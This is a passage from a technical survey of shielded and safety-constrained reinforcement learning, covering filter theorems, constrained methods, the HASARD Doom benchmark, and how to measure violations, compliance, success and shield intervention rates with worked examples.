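With a penalty of −1 on the proposed action, the average outcome falls to −0.60 and forward has an advantage of −0.40. This discourages forward about 30 times as strongly as without the penalty.

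### The dispute over final performance

Researchers disagree about whether shielding lowers the performance an agent can finally reach. One argument is that it can limit exploration. If the shield wrongly blocks the gap in the lava, the agent never discovers the goal on the other side. The agent may also come to depend on the shield, as in the dark lava room described earlier, where blocked moves were its only source of information about the gap. Oh and colleagues call it a misconception that shielding lowers performance, and cite four papers that present this as a drawback, including the one by Yang and colleagues on probabilistic logic shields.

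Their theorem treats the filter $\phi$ as part of the environment. The agent proposes $a$, and the filtered environment responds as the original one would to $\phi(s,a)$:

$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

The filter must be perfect. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe for ever with certainty. A perfect filter always keeps the agent in $\Omega^*$ and changes an action only if the action could lead out of it. Given such a filter and a safe start, Oh and colleagues prove three things:

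1. The agent stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered one.
3. A policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment is also, when run through the same filter, within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the original environment.

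The third result holds because a policy that is already safe never triggers the filter, so it earns the same return in both environments. Any policy the agent runs in the filtered environment also results in the same actions as a safe policy in the original one. The best achievable returns must therefore be equal. Oh and colleagues present this as the first proof that filtering need not lower final performance, although Hunt and colleagues proved a closely related result for their own shield.

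The theorem compares the agent with the best *safe* policy, which may perform poorly. In the version of the lava room where a forward move can skid sideways, a perfect filter blocks the only route to the goal, so the best safe policy earns no reward. The theorem still holds there because the filtered agent does as well as that policy.

The theorem is also consistent with the argument about dependence, because it requires the same filter to stay in place after training. An agent that always proposes moving forward and relies on the shield to turn it to the right can be optimal when judged with that filter in place.

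Two of the assumptions are hard to satisfy when the shield works from images. The first is that the shield is perfect, which it can't be if it can't see a hazard or confuses it with something harmless. The second is that the filter stays the same during training, but a shield based on a learned world model changes as the model learns. Old records may then show the agent choosing forward and turning left in a place where the shield now allows forward.

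### Experiments with filtered training

Oh and colleagues tested their approach with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In one task the car drives to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circles as fast as possible inside a square wall. The agent receives more than 40 measurements rather than pixels. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns both Q-values and a policy.

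They built two filters. The value-based filter uses a learned reachability value like those in the previous section. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by a braking policy, and allows the action only if the car comes to a safe stop. Over five seeds, the rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm that trains under a limit on accumulated safety penalties.

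In the goal-reaching task, both filtered agents ended with about the same return as unfiltered SAC, while CPO took much longer to reach that level. In the circling task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster than the others and achieved a higher return. Oh et al. suggest that high speed near the wall often leads to crashes, so an unfiltered agent wastes more of its training there.

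Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense, since a learned value can be wrong and a mediocre braking policy makes the rollout-based filter too cautious. The results therefore suggest that an agent can perform well with an imperfect filter, at least in two tasks with fixed obstacles. They don't show what the policies would do without their filters.

### Interventions as a training signal

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) train the agent to do without its shield. When the shield intervenes in their method, SAILR, a backup policy takes over in the real environment and steers the agent to safety. The learning algorithm doesn't receive those steps. Instead, it receives the agent's proposed action, a reward of −1 and a move to an absorbing state, where the agent stays and earns nothing. All other rewards lie between 0 and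 1, so triggering the shield is the worst possible outcome in the data the algorithm learns from.

The shield compares each proposal with what the backup policy would do. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the estimated cost of taking action $a$ and then following the backup policy $\mu$, where the cost is essentially the probability of a later violation. The shield intervenes if

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta.$$

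In a state where even the backup policy has a 40% chance of a violation, a shield with a fixed limit of 10% would intervene whatever the agent proposed. With $\eta = 0.05$, SAILR would allow an action with a 42% risk, because the backup policy would hardly do better.

Wagener and colleagues bound the return that the agent loses, when it runs without the shield, compared with any other policy $\pi^*$:

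$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability, averaged over time with discounting, that $\pi^*$ would trigger the shield, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best return in the edited problem. If $P(\pi^*)$ is 1%, the first term is 2% of the highest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it is 50% or more, the first term is at least as large as the highest possible return, so the bound gives no information.

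This bound is consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues. The best safe policy never triggers a perfect filter, so $P(\pi^*)$ is zero and the agent loses only $\varepsilon$. In both analyses, a shield lowers final performance by blocking actions that the best safe policy would take. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often real shields make false interventions.

Wagener and colleagues' second guarantee limits the learned policy's risk without the shield. If $\bar Q$ doesn't underestimate the danger, this risk exceeds the backup policy's estimated risk by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the first term is 5, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Reducing $\eta$ to 0.001 lowers the term to 0.1.

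In simulated robotics tasks, Wagener and colleagues report that SAILR had a small fraction as many unsafe training runs as the baselines, and that its final policies were safe to run without the shield. SAILR's theory assumes that the agent receives the state, so the guarantees don't extend to agents that learn from pixels without further argument.

### Faster learning and switching the shield off

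Carr and colleagues measured how fast agents learned and how much they depended on the shield in six grid environments. The agents received partial information about the state, but no images. The shield masks actions based on belief supports, so the agents always executed the actions they proposed.

Rewards were rare in these environments, and a shield can lead an agent to its first reward before it has learned anything. In a maze of traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, the random agent couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, learned much faster with the shield than without it. In another environment, where the agent must escape a faster robot, the shield raised the random agent's success rate only from about 1% to 8%, and learning hardly improved. The shield rarely restricted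 the agent there, and the collisions it prevented were already unlikely.

When Carr and colleagues gave REINFORCE the full state, it quickly learned the best policy in all six environments even without a shield. The faster learning with a shield may therefore depend on missing information and rare rewards. It also depended on the algorithm, since deep Q-learning struggled to find the best policy even with a shield.

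To measure how much the agent depends on the shield, Carr and colleagues switched it off after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. The table shows violations in runs of 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six environments. The numbers must be totals, although the paper labels them "per episode", because an episode can contain at most one violation.

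| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

If the sudden switch-off came after 1,000 episodes in all these runs, the 1,867 violations happened in 47% of the remaining 4,000 episodes. That is not much better than the 63% for agents that never had a shield. The agents had learned to reach the goal, but not which actions the mask had been removing. With a gradual fade, the shield still blocked most forbidden actions at first, but some occasionally got through and earned a large negative reward. The claim by Carr and colleagues that agents stay safe without the shield is therefore nearly true after a gradual fade, but not after a sudden switch-off.

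The agents in this experiment's learning curves received the belief support as an input. The shield used the same information to make its decisions, so the agents could learn to imitate the shield. The agent in the dark lava room couldn't do this, however slowly the shield faded, because its images don't show the lava.

### Cost constraints instead of a shield

Much of the work on safe learning from pixels uses no shield and limits the average cost instead. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, introduced an early method, Safe SLAC. Like the world models described earlier, it compresses images into a latent state $z$, from which a reward critic $Q^r$ and a safety critic $Q^c$ estimate future reward and cost. Apart from a term that encourages exploration, the policy learns to maximise

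$$Q^r(z,a) - \lambda\, Q^c(z,a).$$

The weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises when the cost of a training episode is above the budget $d$ and falls when it is below. Hogewind and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ using the real cost of each episode because the safety critic's estimates were too biased for the agent to learn safe policies.

This adjustment explains why a constraint on average cost permits violations. With a budget of 25, an episode that costs 60 raises $\lambda$, but only after the full cost has been incurred. If the agent then avoids so much risk that an episode costs 10, $\lambda$ falls and the agent takes more risks again. The method therefore moves the average cost towards the budget whenever risk brings reward. A budget of zero would stop $\lambda$ from falling, but the agent would still need violations to learn what to avoid, whereas a correct shield prevents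 even the first one.

Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on six Safety Gym tasks with 64 × 64 camera images, a cost budget of 25 per episode and three seeds. Training begins with 60,000 steps of random actions, with no limit on cost. By the end, the average cost was within the budget in all but one task, where a robot with legs exceeded it slightly. Tripling the learning rate for $\lambda$ made that robot much safer but lowered its reward. In the box-pushing task, where the box blocks the camera, the agent stayed within the budget but earned little reward.

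Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, apply the constraint to individual states instead of whole episodes. They train a function of the latent state to be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and to satisfy a condition on how its value changes from one step to the next. The idea comes from the control barrier functions described in the previous section. They add a penalty to the policy's training loss when the policy breaks these conditions in imagined futures, but they don't use the function to check actions at run time.

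On the same six tasks, the trained agents had lower costs than those trained with Safe SLAC or LAMBDA, another constrained method that learns from pixels. The total cost during training was also lower, except in one navigation task. Rewards were mostly similar or higher. Zhan and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used. They write that violations are unavoidable in their setting, because the agent starts with no knowledge of the hazards and sees only part of its surroundings.

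A learned shield has the same limitation. Goodall and Belardinelli tested one in Safety Gym, and it still allowed thousands of violations, though fewer than constrained training did.

### HASARD, a benchmark with first-person images

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents a harder set of tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees 160 × 120 colour images with a 90-degree first-person view, so much of the room is always out of sight.

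| Task | Goal | What adds cost |
|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Carry weapons back to the start | Carrying too much |
| Remedy Rush | Collect health items | Picking up poison |
| Collateral Damage | Hit moving targets with rockets | Harming neutral units |
| Volcanic Venture | Jump between platforms to collect items | Standing on lava |
| Precipice Plunge | Climb down a cave | Damage from falls |
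| Detonator's Dilemma | Blow up barrels | Harming neutral units or itself |

Each task has three levels. The higher levels add new difficulties as well as changing the settings. In Volcanic Venture, for example, the platforms change position at level 2 and also sway at level 3.

Tomilin and colleagues compared ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, with five variants. PPOCost subtracts costs from the reward. PPOLag adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, and PPOPID uses a controller to adjust it more smoothly. PPOSauté adds safety information to the agent's state, and P3O adds a penalty to PPO's objective. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, with five seeds per method. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode, in that order.

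| Method | Remedy Rush, level 1 | Remedy Rush, level 3 | Collateral Damage, level 1 | Collateral Damage, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8 / 52.4 | 53.2 / 68.3 | 78.6 / 41.1 | 34.9 / 84.4 |
| PPOCost | 28.2 / 6.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 68.7 / 24.0 | 3.9 / 1.4 |
| PPOLag | 36.4 / 5.3 | 8.0 / 9.7 | 29.1 / 5.6 | 12.2 / 5.3 |
| PPOSauté | 20.5 / 9.2 | 1.2 / 3.5 | 26.1 / 7.1 | 2.7 / 2.8 |
| PPOPID | 38.2 / 4.9 | 13.5 / 5.1 | 43.3 / 5.0 | 14.5 / 5.0 |
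| P3O | 37.9 / 4.8 | 14.3 / 4.2 | 46.5 / 6.0 | 13.6 / 4.1 |

Tomilin and colleagues consider PPOPID the most effective method overall. Its costs in these tasks are almost the same at both levels, as expected from a method that steers cost towards a budget, but its reward falls by about two-thirds. PPOCost's results show how hard it is to choose a penalty. At level 1 of Collateral Damage the agent still had a cost of 24, while at level 3 of Remedy Rush it collected almost nothing, good or bad. With PPOLag, a tighter budget lowered the agent's reward.

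Part of the difficulty is visual. When Tomilin and colleagues gave every type of object in one task's images its own fixed colour, PPOPID earned 21% more reward at a similar cost. In the cave task, adding the distance of every pixel raised PPO's reward by 34%.

None of the six baselines is a shield, so these results don't show whether a shield would do better. The Doom engine can label every pixel with the object it belongs to, and researchers could use those labels to train a recogniser and check its mistakes.

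## Measuring compliance and task success

The experiments described so far measure safety in different ways. He et al. counted violations per test episode and over all of training, Han et al. reported the share of training episodes with a forbidden move, and Tomilin et al. reported the mean cost per episode. Which of two agents looks safer can depend on the measure used.

### Definitions

Suppose an experimenter runs $N$ episodes. Episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps, contains $v_i$ violations and has a cost of $c_{i,t}$ at step $t$. Let $u_i$ be 1 if the episode contains at least one violation and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

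| Measure | Formula | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per step | $\sum_i v_i \,/\, \sum_i T_i$ | Steps |
| Violations per episode | $\sum_i v_i \,/\, N$ | Episodes |
| Total training violations | $\sum_i v_i$ over all training episodes | None, so it grows with the length of training |
| Compliance rate | $\sum_i (1-u_i) \,/\, N$ | Episodes |
| Mean cost, compared with a budget $d$ | $\sum_i \sum_t c_{i,t} \,/\, N$ | Episodes |
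| Success rate | $\sum_i y_i \,/\, N$ | Episodes |
| Safe success rate | $\sum_i y_i(1-u_i) \,/\, N$ | Episodes |

Zhan and colleagues divide the total cost of training by the number of training steps and call the result cost regret. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) calls the same quantity total cost rate and also defines an episodic cost rate, the number of unsafe steps in an episode divided by the episode's length. Averaging the episodic rate over episodes can give a very different result from dividing total cost by total steps. If an agent commits one violation in an episode of 10 steps and none in an episode of 190, the average of the two rates is 5%, but the agent violated the rule on only 0.5% of its steps.

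Experimenters also have to decide what counts as one violation. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested eight vision-language models that steered a delivery robot through simulated city streets. In their benchmark, prolonged contact with a pedestrian can count as several collisions, while walking on the road outside a crossing counts once per excursion, however long it lasts. The compliance rate avoids this problem because a single violation makes an episode non-compliant, but it treats a brief touch the same as a long series of crashes.

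A mean cost within budget reveals little about individual episodes. With a budget of 25, one agent might have a cost of 0 in 80 episodes and 100 in the other 20, while a second has a cost of 20 in every episode. Both have a mean cost of 20, but their compliance rates, meaning the share of episodes with no cost, are 80% and zero. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore also reports the average cost over the worst half of the test episodes, which would be 40 for the first agent and 20 for the second. It also proposes a measure for training based on the number of consecutive costly steps.

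### When a violation ends the episode

Suppose the lava room also has hot tiles. Stepping on one is a violation, but the episode continues, whereas lava ends it. One agent always walks straight ahead and enters the lava on its second step. Another reaches the goal in 20 steps and touches two hot tiles on the way.

| Agent | Violations per episode | Violations per step | Violations in 1,000 steps |
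|---|---|---|---|
| Walks into the lava | 1 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Reaches the goal | 2 | 0.1 | 100 |

When violations are counted per episode, the agent that always dies looks twice as safe as the agent that reaches the goal, because the lava ends the episode before anything else can go wrong. The agent that reaches the goal looks five times as safe when violations are counted per step. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* warns about this effect in a task with a simulated hopping robot, where agents might learn to end episodes early and so have a low cost.

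Violations per step can also mislead. If an agent touched two hot tiles and then turned on the spot for 180 steps until time ran out, its rate would drop to about 0.01. Reporting both rates along with the average episode length lets readers detect either problem.

Collisions per distance travelled are sometimes a better measure than collisions per episode. Xu and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on driving data from their simulator and compared it with the same model given only a written prompt. On two maps not used in training, the trained model had 1.59 collisions per episode and the prompted one had 9.16, or 5.8 times as many. Per 100 metres of progress, the prompted model had 8.9 times as many. The per-episode ratio was lower because the prompted model reached its destination in only a quarter of the episodes and so covered less distance in each.

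The same choice affects learning curves. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) plots reward against training steps instead of games, because a shield prevents early losses and so makes games longer. After an equal number of games, the shielded agents would have trained for more steps, which would have favoured them in the comparison.

### One hundred episodes

Suppose an agent runs 100 test episodes with these results:

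| | No violation | At least one violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Task not completed | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The success rate is 80%, the compliance rate is 74% and the safe success rate is 62%. The third rate can't be calculated from the first two. Multiplying them gives 59%, which would be right only if success and compliance were independent. Given only the first two rates, the safe success rate could be anywhere from 54%, if every episode with a violation succeeded (80 − 26), to 74%, if every compliant episode succeeded.

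*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the safe success rate from the success rate to get an unsafe success rate, which is 18% here. This rate is worth reporting separately because it counts unsafe episodes that would satisfy an observer who checked only the final outcome. Reporting the full table, which has only four numbers, is better still.

Compliance alone is easy to achieve. An agent that turns on the spot in the lava room until time runs out has a compliance rate of 100%, a violation rate of zero whatever the denominator, and a cost of zero, but its success rate is also zero. Training can lead to nearly the same result, as it did for the PPO agent with a cost penalty at the hardest level of one HASARD task. Experimenters can include a baseline agent that does nothing. If it scores as well as the shielded agent on safety, readers can learn little about the shield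 from the safety score.

Standing still is not always safe when other things move. Xu and colleagues trained one policy to imitate an expert's actions. When it always took its most probable action, it sometimes waited forever at pedestrian crossings. It reached the destination in 34% of episodes, compared with 87.5% when it sampled its actions, and had more collisions per episode (7.2 against 5.3), probably in part because other actors kept running into it.

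### Two meanings of "success rate"

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A learned safety critic determines whether each training update should raise the reward or restore safety. The finished policy runs without a shield, despite the method's name. The paper's "success rate" is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without any violation, so the agent in the table above would score 62%. Xu and colleagues would report a success rate of 80% for the same agent and list the 62% separately as safe success.

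This difference affects how to read ShieldVLA's main result. Averaged over five environments, Tayal and Nambi report a task success rate 0.13 higher than that of SafeVLA, an earlier method that uses a cost constraint. The robot may have reached more goals, or it may have reached the same number with fewer violations. Both would be improvements, but only the first would mean that the robot got better at its task. In the table of 100 episodes, removing the violations from 13 of the 18 unsafe successes would raise the safe success rate from 62% to 75% without any more goals being reached. Tayal and Nambi also report the mean cost per episode, but we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

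Xu and colleagues found a wide gap between the two rates. Across three levels of difficulty, the eight models they tested reached their destination in 94.4% of episodes but did so safely in only 0.7%, or six of 864. An episode counts as a safe success only if the robot has no collisions, touches no trip hazard, oil or water, and commits no traffic violation. This standard is strict enough that an episode fails if a pedestrian walks into the robot while it waits, or if the robot touches a puddle, even though puddles don't affect its movement in this simulator. The models would probably have done badly under a more lenient rule too, since even the one with the fewest collisions averaged about 20 per episode.

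Most of these collisions happened while a model was still choosing its next action. Xu and colleagues repeated the hardest level with the simulator paused during each decision. The success rate was similar with pauses (91.3%) and without them (94.1%), but without pauses safe success fell from 19.8% to 0.7% and collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per episode. The written instructions also differed between the two modes, so the pauses may not explain the whole difference.

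None of the models had a shield, but the problem applies to shields too, because they also take time to compute. The probabilistic logic shield sometimes needed 27 seconds in Pacman, but even a delay that long doesn't affect the agent's performance if the simulator pauses until the shield finishes. To test how the shield would work on a moving robot, an experimenter has to keep the simulation running while the shield computes.

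### Success in training and in evaluation

A success rate from training describes a policy that keeps changing. If success rises steadily from 0 to 100%, the average over training is 50%, even though the final policy succeeds every time. The agent also explores during training. Suppose a trained policy never enters the lava, but the learning algorithm replaces its choice with a random one of the three actions 10% of the time. At each step where the agent faces lava, it moves forward with a probability of about 0.033. Over an episode with five such steps, it has a 16% chance of dying. Without a shield, this policy would have a compliance rate of 84% in training and 100% in evaluation. With a correct shield, compliance would be 100% in both, even for a much worse policy.

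Freezing the policy and turning off exploration during evaluation removes these complications. After every 1,000 training episodes, *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) sets the exploration rate to zero and runs 1,000 test episodes, with the shield still on for the shielded agents.

Training violations should be reported separately from test violations, particularly if the agent might later train on a physical robot. On generated grids, latent shielding prevented most test violations but few training violations, so reporting either count alone would be misleading.

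Agents should also be tested on levels they haven't trained on. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) found that agents with a perfect record in their training environments could fail dangerously in unseen ones. In grid worlds, simple changes reduced catastrophes considerably. One of these was a learned shield, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Similar methods made no significant difference in CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. However, the uncertainty of a group of networks helped predict whether a catastrophe was a few steps away, so it could have been used to decide when a human should step in.

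Test levels can be new in layout or in appearance. Moving the gap in the lava to another row tests whether the agent has learned to look for the gap. Painting the lava blue tests whether the policy and the shield can still recognise lava. A shield that reads the simulator's true state would pass the second test automatically, while one with a recogniser trained on orange lava might fail completely. For a learned shield, the experimenter has to keep the test levels out of the shield's training and calibration data, as well as the policy's training data.

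Tayal and Nambi tested the effect of changing the colours and lighting of their simulated scenes after training. With both changes, a wheeled robot's success rate fell only from 54% to 51%, but its mean cost per episode rose from 6.9 to 10.7. Their success rate already excludes episodes with violations, so it barely changed when the violations in those episodes became more frequent or more severe.

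### Evaluating with the shield on and off

An evaluation measures the shielded policy when the shield is on and what the base policy has learned when it is off. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports both for a two-player version of Snake. The shield used a model of the opponent to calculate the risk of a collision in each corridor, and it blocked the corridors that were too dangerous. The agents received a symbolic map of the board, not raw pixels, and their reward encouraged them to cut the opponent off, a risky way to play. An "informed" shield also gave the agent a penalty of 100 for every blocked action. The table shows wins in 1,000 games after training.

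| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive informed shield | 741 | 925 |

Testing only with the shield on would have made the four agents look equally good. With the shield off, the agent trained without one was clearly the best, because it had learned from its own collisions. Penalties from the informed shields reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

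The first row also includes an agent that trained without a shield and received one only for the test, a comparison that many papers leave out. This agent won 913 games, about as many as the agent that trained with the strict shield, so shielded training brought no lasting advantage in wins in this game. A simpler agent in the same paper did benefit from shielded training. With the shield on during the test, it won 96 games out of 100 after shielded training and 54 after unshielded training. To separate the effect of learning with a shield from the effect of having one during the test, an experimenter needs all four combinations of training and testing with and without a shield.

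The agent that relies on its shield to find the gap in the dark lava room would score perfectly with the shield on and terribly with it off. Which result matters more depends on whether the shield will stay in place after the test. If it will, the result with the shield on predicts performance. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues for including the filter in training because the agent then learns on the same system that the evaluation will measure. A shield that reads a simulator's true state usually can't be used outside the simulator, so the result without the shield is the relevant one.

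Even when the shield will stay on, testing the agent without it shows how much compliance depends on the shield. Suppose two agents both comply in 98% of episodes with the shield on, but without it one complies in 95% and the other in 40%. If dirt on the camera disables the shield in 5% of episodes, the first agent's overall compliance is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 95%, or about 98%. The second agent's is about 95%, so it has more than twice as many episodes with a violation. Turning the shield off on a physical robot could cause the accidents the shield is meant to prevent, so this test should be run in a simulator.

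### Counting violations independently of the shield

An experimenter can't use the shield's own records to count violations. Suppose an agent tries to step into lava 100 times, and the shield's recogniser detects the lava 95 times. The shield blocks those 95 moves, and the agent enters the lava the other five times. A count based on the recogniser's output would be zero, because the recogniser missed the lava in all five violations. With a worse recogniser that missed the lava 20 times, the count would also be zero, and the shield would seem to have achieved this with only 80 interventions.

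For this reason, the label has to come from the true state. In the lava room, the evaluation code can check whether the agent's coordinates match those of a lava cell. A shield that works from images can still be tested this way, as long as the label goes to the experimenter's log and not to the agent or the shield.

Sah and colleagues separated enforcing compliance from measuring it in a setting without images, where language models handled airline and retail requests and a verifier could reject their actions. A fixed audit script searched the finished records for violations, independently of the verifier's decisions. The separate audit mattered because, after three attempts at a step, the system carried out the last proposal even if the verifier had rejected it. The verifier intercepted non-compliant actions in up to 94% of episodes, yet the safe success rate was below 5% in most settings.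 Sah and colleagues checked the script with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test, so this check was less independent than the script itself.

Labels from a simulator can also be incomplete. The software of Xu and colleagues detects contact with oil, water and trip hazards only at the end of each action. It may therefore not record a robot crossing an oil patch in the middle of a four-metre move, which could favour models that tend to choose long moves. Giacobbe and colleagues used the same labelling function to guide the shield and to define violations in their Atari experiments. If a rule checked for the wrong pixel colour, the shield would miss the hazard and the resulting violation would not be counted. Watching a sample of recorded episodes, including some that the software labelled safe, is a slow but effective way to find such mistakes.

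The experimenter cannot read a physical robot's true state directly, so they need a second source of evidence, such as contact sensors, a ceiling camera or people who review the video. If the reviewers see only the robot's own camera images, they will miss some of the hazards that the shield misses, including anything out of view.

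## Measuring how often the shield intervenes

Two agents with the same compliance rate can depend on their shields to very different degrees. Experimenters usually measure this dependence by the intervention rate, the share of steps at which the shield changes the agent's proposed action. They can log this rate without access to the true state, but it is easy to misread.

### Three ways to count

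Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, define the rate as an average over the states that the shielded policy visits. For a base policy $\pi$ that samples its actions, the definition becomes

$$IR = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\big[\Pr_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}(a \notin \nabla(s))\big],$$

where $d$ is the distribution of those states and $\nabla(s)$ is the allowed set. The choice of states matters. Without a shield, an agent that walks into the lava ends its episode there, while a shielded agent survives and can propose the same move again.

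Sah and colleagues report two other counts, the share of episodes with at least one block and the average number of blocks per episode. Suppose one agent reaches the goal in 20 steps without a block in 99 episodes. In the hundredth, it gets stuck in front of the lava for 200 steps, and the shield blocks every second action. For another agent, the shield blocks one action in each of 100 episodes of 20 steps. Both agents average one block per episode, but the share of episodes with a block is 1% for the first and 100% for the second.

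| Measure | Agent that got stuck once | Agent corrected in every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 4.6% | 5% |
| Interventions per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Episodes with any intervention | 1% | 100% |

Sah and colleagues also measure the recovery rate, the share of episodes with an intervention that still end in success. This rate is zero for the agent that got stuck and 100% for the other agent if it always reaches the goal. In their tests with language models, the recovery rate ranged from almost zero to 21%.

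### Masks, projections and reweighted policies

With a mask there are no overrides to count, because the agent never gets to propose a forbidden action. The experimenter can instead log the probability that the base policy would have given to the forbidden actions:

$$M(s) = \sum_{a \notin \nabla(s)} \pi(a \mid s).$$

In the lava room at (2, 2), facing east, the base policy gives forward a probability of 0.7, so $M = 0.7$. An override with the same allowed set would intervene with the same probability, so the average of $M$ over the visited states is comparable to an intervention rate. To compute $M$, the experimenter must save the network's probabilities before applying the mask. $M$ can stay high in an agent that performs well, because training under a mask doesn't correct the scores of masked actions.

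Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure masks differently, dividing the average size of the allowed set during an episode by its size when the system is at rest in its target position. This ratio measures how much freedom the mask leaves the agent, regardless of which actions the agent would choose. A higher ratio means the mask restricts the agent less, so a value of 0.8 doesn't mean the mask intervened on 80% of steps.

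For continuous actions such as steering angles, the size of corrections matters as well as their frequency. *Safety Filtering While Training* measures how unsafe a proposed action was by its squared distance from the executed action. If a shield changes 50 of 1,000 actions by 0.01 each, its intervention rate is 5% and its squared corrections add up to 0.005. If it changes five of the 1,000 by 1 each, the rate falls to 0.5%, but the sum rises to 5. The experimenter also needs to ignore differences below a small tolerance, or rounding errors in the shield's optimiser will count as interventions.

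A shield that reweights probabilities may change the policy slightly at every step. Here the total variation between the base policy and the shielded policy $\pi^+$ is a suitable measure:

$$TV(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi^+(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)|.$$

In the probabilistic-logic example, the shield changed the action probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.20, 0.54, 0.27), a total variation of about 0.50. The executed action must therefore differ from the base policy's choice on at least about half of visits. For a mask that rescales the remaining probabilities, total variation equals $M$, so both kinds of shield can be compared on the same scale.

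### Two shields with ten misses each

Suppose an experimenter records 1,000 images and the action an agent proposed for each, and 40 of these actions were unsafe. Two shields then judge the same 1,000 proposals. Using recorded data keeps the comparison fair, because in live runs each shield would lead the agent into different states.

| | Shield A | Shield B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions blocked | 30 | 30 |
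| Unsafe actions allowed (missed hazards) | 10 | 10 |
| Safe actions blocked (false interventions) | 60 | 0 |
| Safe actions allowed | 900 | 960 |
| Intervention rate | 9% | 3% |

Shield A intervenes three times as often as Shield B but stops no more unsafe actions. Both shields miss 10 of the 40 unsafe actions (25%). Shield A also blocks 60 of the 960 safe actions (6.25%), so two-thirds of its interventions are false. A useless shield that blocked 30 safe actions and no unsafe ones would have the same 3% intervention rate as Shield B.

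Let $u$ be the share of proposals that are unsafe, $m$ the share of unsafe proposals that the shield misses, and $f$ the share of safe proposals that it blocks. Then

$$IR = u(1-m) + (1-u)f.$$

For Shield A this gives 0.04 × 0.75 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 0.09. If the agent improves and makes only 20 unsafe proposals per 1,000, Shield B's rate halves to 1.5%, but Shield A's falls only from 9% to 7.6%, because most of its interventions are on safe proposals.

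Krasowski and colleagues study verified shields, for which $m$ is zero by construction as long as the model and the observations are accurate enough. With images, both $m$ and $f$ depend on what information the recogniser or encoder retains. In the maze experiment of Mootz and colleagues, using a different encoder roughly halved $f$.

### Labelling actions by replaying them

An override destroys the evidence about whether it was necessary, because the environment never executes the blocked action. A simulator can recover that evidence:

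1. Before each action, the evaluation code saves the simulator's complete state.
2. The real run continues with whatever action the shield chose.
3. A second copy of the simulator loads the saved state, executes the proposed action and continues for a fixed number of steps.
4. The code checks the true state in the copy for violations and labels the proposed action.

A blocked action that turns out to be safe is a false intervention, and an allowed action that turns out to be unsafe is a missed hazard. Neither the agent nor the shield receives anything from the copy, so the labels don't affect training.

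The replay should run at least as far as the shield looks ahead, because harm may appear several steps after the action that caused it. In the ice corridor, an agent that steps from cell 0 onto the ice reaches the lava on the seventh step, counting that first one. A five-step replay would label a block at cell 0 as false, although it was the only block that could have saved the agent. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that interrupts the agent if its action proves unsafe within the next $N$ steps. A one-step replay would count many of this shield's early interventions as mistakes.

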